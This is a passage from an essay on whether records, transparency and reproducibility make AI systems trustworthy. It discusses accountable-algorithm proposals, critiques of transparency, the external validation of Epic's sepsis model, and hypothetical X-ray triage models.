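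Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma say their account doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere in the same paper call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing a model's reliability. Durán and Jongsma's position is easier to defend without that remark.

### Checking decisions without publishing the code

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes a legal argument that disclosing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair. Most people can't read code, and experts struggle to predict a program's behavior from it. With machine learning, the code shows only how the system learned, while the rule it applies is in the weights. Publication can also defeat a system's purpose. If tax authorities published the signs of fraud they look for, cheats would avoid those signs.

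Even complete disclosure can fail to reveal abuse. The United States awards some visas by lottery. A corrupt official could rerun the lottery program until a favoured applicant won, and someone who had the code and the full list of applicants couldn't tell, because any winner is a possible result of a random draw.

Kroll and colleagues would instead design systems to prove what they call procedural regularity. The operator has to show that it applied the same rule to everyone, that it fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and that anyone with the rule and the inputs could reproduce each decision. No interested party may control any random numbers used in the decisions. Cryptography can prove much of this without revealing the rule.

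This scheme is a strong alternative to publishing records, but the records still have to exist. The operator needs a dependable record of the rule and the date, and a way to reproduce each decision. If anything, the scheme is stricter about reproducibility than most of the guidelines, though it applies only to individual decisions, not to training. The X-ray company could meet its requirements by depositing hashes of its weights and cut-off and logging each image's score, even if nobody could retrain the model.

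Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one. They describe further techniques for avoiding discrimination, but Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools can't guarantee the absence of bias because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. The X-ray model could apply one cut-off to every patient and still miss more cases among older patients. Someone has to compare its results with what happened to the patients to find this out.

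### Records that nobody can use

Other critics doubt that transparency would do much good even if a developer published everything. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. They argue that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it or being able to govern it.

Some of their points are practical. An organisation can bury an awkward fact by handing over so many documents that nobody finds it. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. For example, a patient already in hospital C could do little after learning from the X-ray company's model card that the system catches 60% of urgent cases there. If nobody with power acts on the information, people may become more cynical.

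The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* similarly argues that published material is often not accessible, intelligible or assessable to people with less time or knowledge. It calls for actual communication, supported by a culture in which employees know the standards they must meet. A one-page model card comes closer to such communication than a full technical file.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that transparency can encourage deception. As Nguyen summarises her view in *Transparency is Surveillance*, people who must publish their reasons will conceal the real ones and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the result can be worse when experts stay honest, because they may begin to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise.

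For the X-ray model, this could happen during labelling. An experienced radiologist may mark an image as urgent because it looks wrong to her, before she can explain why. If she needs a manager to approve a written reason for each label, she may invent one or leave the image marked as routine. The dataset would be tidier, but the model trained on it would be worse.

These critics are right that publication isn't enough, but most of their objections are about publishing to people who can't use the material. An auditor can compare patient codes without the public understanding them, and a radiologist can review a colleague's hunch without demanding a reason that a manager would accept. The objection about power is harder to answer, because a competent reader may find a fault and still be unable to get anyone to fix it. New York's hiring audits had that weakness, which calls for stronger enforcement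 rather than fewer records.

### Whether reproducible work is good work

Reproducibility also has critics. In *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, Drummond (2009) shares Gundersen's low opinion of exact reruns, which he calls "replicability" (the reverse of the usage here). He also doubts that collecting everyone's code would be worth the effort.

In *Rethinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, Leonelli (2018) objects to using reproducibility as a general measure of good research. Researchers who run a computer program can reasonably expect to get the same result again because they control nearly everything that affects it. Researchers who study people or places in circumstances that won't recur can't expect this, but that doesn't make their work worse.

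Her distinction is useful within a single AI product. The company can expect its training program to give similar scores each time, but it can't expect two radiologists to label every difficult image the same way. If they always agreed, the company should check whether they had copied from each other. A good record of the labelling includes the disagreements. A rule that rewarded only repeatable steps would give the company a reason to hide those disagreements behind a single agreed label.

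Drummond underestimates what people can find by reading shared code as well as running it, as Kapoor and Narayanan did with the civil war papers. A hospital should still prefer an independent test on new patients to an exact rerun, but it should want the code available in case the test result differs from the original.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model can be used to test how much outsiders need from a developer. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

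Researchers compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

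At the cut-off examined, the model produced alerts in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709, and about one alert in eight was correct. A hospital can choose a different cut-off to reduce either the misses or the false alarms, but that wouldn't change the AUC, which covers every possible cut-off.

To discover this, the researchers needed the model's scores and good records of their own patients, including which ones had developed sepsis and when, but not Epic's training data or code. This is evidence against the claim that outsiders need a developer's documents to judge a system. Reproducing Epic's own test might have been misleading, since a faithful rerun could have confirmed the higher figures.

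Epic's records would have been much more useful for explaining the gap. The two sets of patients may have differed, or the two teams may have defined sepsis differently or counted warnings from different moments. Outsiders can't work out how much each factor contributed without knowing exactly how Epic tested the model. Hospitals could also have asked such questions before installing the model, but the gap became public only after the model was in wide use.

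One hospital's result makes a strong case for testing such models locally, though it doesn't establish how the model performed elsewhere. A small hospital with few sepsis cases and no statisticians may find local testing difficult, so it depends much more on the developer's records than a large university hospital does.

### Whether making records improves systems

People who have to explain their work may notice more of its faults. Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggest that preparing methods for others to reproduce can reveal biases and shortcomings to researchers before they publish. This is plausible, but plausibility is weak evidence. Careful teams probably keep better records and also build better models, so a comparison of documented and undocumented systems would not separate the effect of keeping records from the effect of being careful.

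Boyd (2021) ran a more direct test in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. She asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked on a problem using a flawed dataset, and gave some of them a datasheet for it. The datasheet helped the engineers who had it notice and understand ethical problems.

This is encouraging, but the study was small, and engineers who know that a researcher is listening may read a datasheet more attentively than they would in their usual work. The study also tested people who received a finished datasheet, whereas Gebru and colleagues hoped that the main benefit would go to the people who write one. Testing that would need a separate experiment. The engineers also did not build products that could be compared for safety.

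Studies of trust labels are even less relevant to whether a system can be trustworthy without these records. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels that certify an AI system as trustworthy. The labels increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, more so when the stakes were high. A label on the X-ray model would probably have the same effect whether the model caught 90% of urgent cases or 60%, because participants see the label but not the urgent cases the model misses.

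Véliz and colleagues warn of automation complacency, people's tendency to overestimate the reliability of systems that support their decisions. Researchers could test whether labels help people rely on the right models by giving radiologists a good model and a poor one, with and without accurate labels, and counting how often they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. If a label made radiologists follow both correct and wrong advice more often, it would have raised their trust without improving their judgement.

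The evidence that reproducibility leads to improvement comes mostly from individual cases, such as the debugging at DeepSeek and the bugs found when an AI agent repaired other researchers' code. These cases make a good argument for repeatability inside a company, but they give less support to requiring that outsiders be able to repeat the training, because the company's own engineers get most of the benefit whether or not outsiders can repeat it.

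A large company could run the missing experiment by randomly choosing half of its projects to keep full records from the start, letting the others work as usual, and having testers who don't know which is which look for faults in the finished models. This would be expensive, and the comparison would be imperfect because the teams would talk to each other, but even a rough result would be more useful to legislators than another survey about labels.

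### A harmful system with perfect records

Complete records don't guarantee that a system is trustworthy. Suppose the X-ray company builds another model, which predicts how much each patient's insurer will pay, and a private hospital uses it to see the most profitable patients first. The datasheet is complete, the model card openly describes this purpose, and any university can retrain the model and get bit-identical weights. An uninsured man with a collapsed lung would still wait until the afternoon because treating him is less profitable.

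The harm comes from the system's purpose, not from a fault in its records, and reproducibility only ensures that other hospitals can cause the same harm. Complete records are therefore not enough to make a system trustworthy, unless "trustworthy" means only that a system does what its makers say.

The records still have some value here, because a regulator or journalist who reads the card can see at once what the hospital is doing. If the company had described its product as "optimising patient flow", the man's family might never have found out why he waited. But knowing the reason helps future patients only if someone can make the hospital stop.

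### A reliable system with none

Suppose a hospital finds a model on an old computer, and nobody knows who trained it or on what images. For a year, the staff let it score new X-rays without using its scores to reorder the queue, while radiologists read every image as usual. The model flags 540 of the year's 600 urgent cases (90%, with a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%) and few of the routine ones. This is better evidence than the X-ray company had from its 200 test cases.

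The hospital would be justified in using this model to reorder the queue without a datasheet or training record, as long as the patients and scanners are similar and nobody changes the model file. Leakage is also less of a worry because the year's images were taken after the model was trained, although some returning patients may have had earlier X-rays in the training data.

But the hospital now has records, because it wrote down 600 outcomes, the scores and the version of the file. If the staff had only used the model for a year and felt that it was rather good, it would have been just as reliable, but they would have had much less reason to think so. The minimum a hospital needs is a record of the tests and of the patients in them. Records of the model's development are valuable, but tests can replace them, at least until something changes. If the hospital buys a new scanner, without them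 it can't look up whether the training data included similar images, so it has to test the model again.

How far such counting can replace the other records depends on how bad a failure would be. If a system has handled 300 cases without a serious failure, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, because

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

For a queue that a radiologist checks anyway, a 1% failure rate may be acceptable. If a failure would kill a patient and the hospital wants a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 cases without a failure to show that the rate is that low. At 6,000 X-rays a year, that would take 50 years. Observing one hospital is therefore not a practical way to establish such a rate. The case for safety has to draw on evidence from many sites, or on how people designed, built and checked the system, and much of that evidence exists only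 in records.

It also matters whether anyone would notice a failure. If the hospital let the model remove low-scoring images from the queue, radiologists would no longer catch its misses, so a year without complaints would be very weak evidence that the model was reliable. The hospital would need radiologists to keep reading a random sample of the removed images, and before starting, it would want to know what data the model was trained on and who had tested it.

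Reproducing the training exactly rarely matters in these situations. It would matter to a hospital that suspected tampering, because a year of good results can't rule out a fault that appears only on one unusual kind of image. Most hospitals would get more for their money by testing the model on another few hundred urgent cases.
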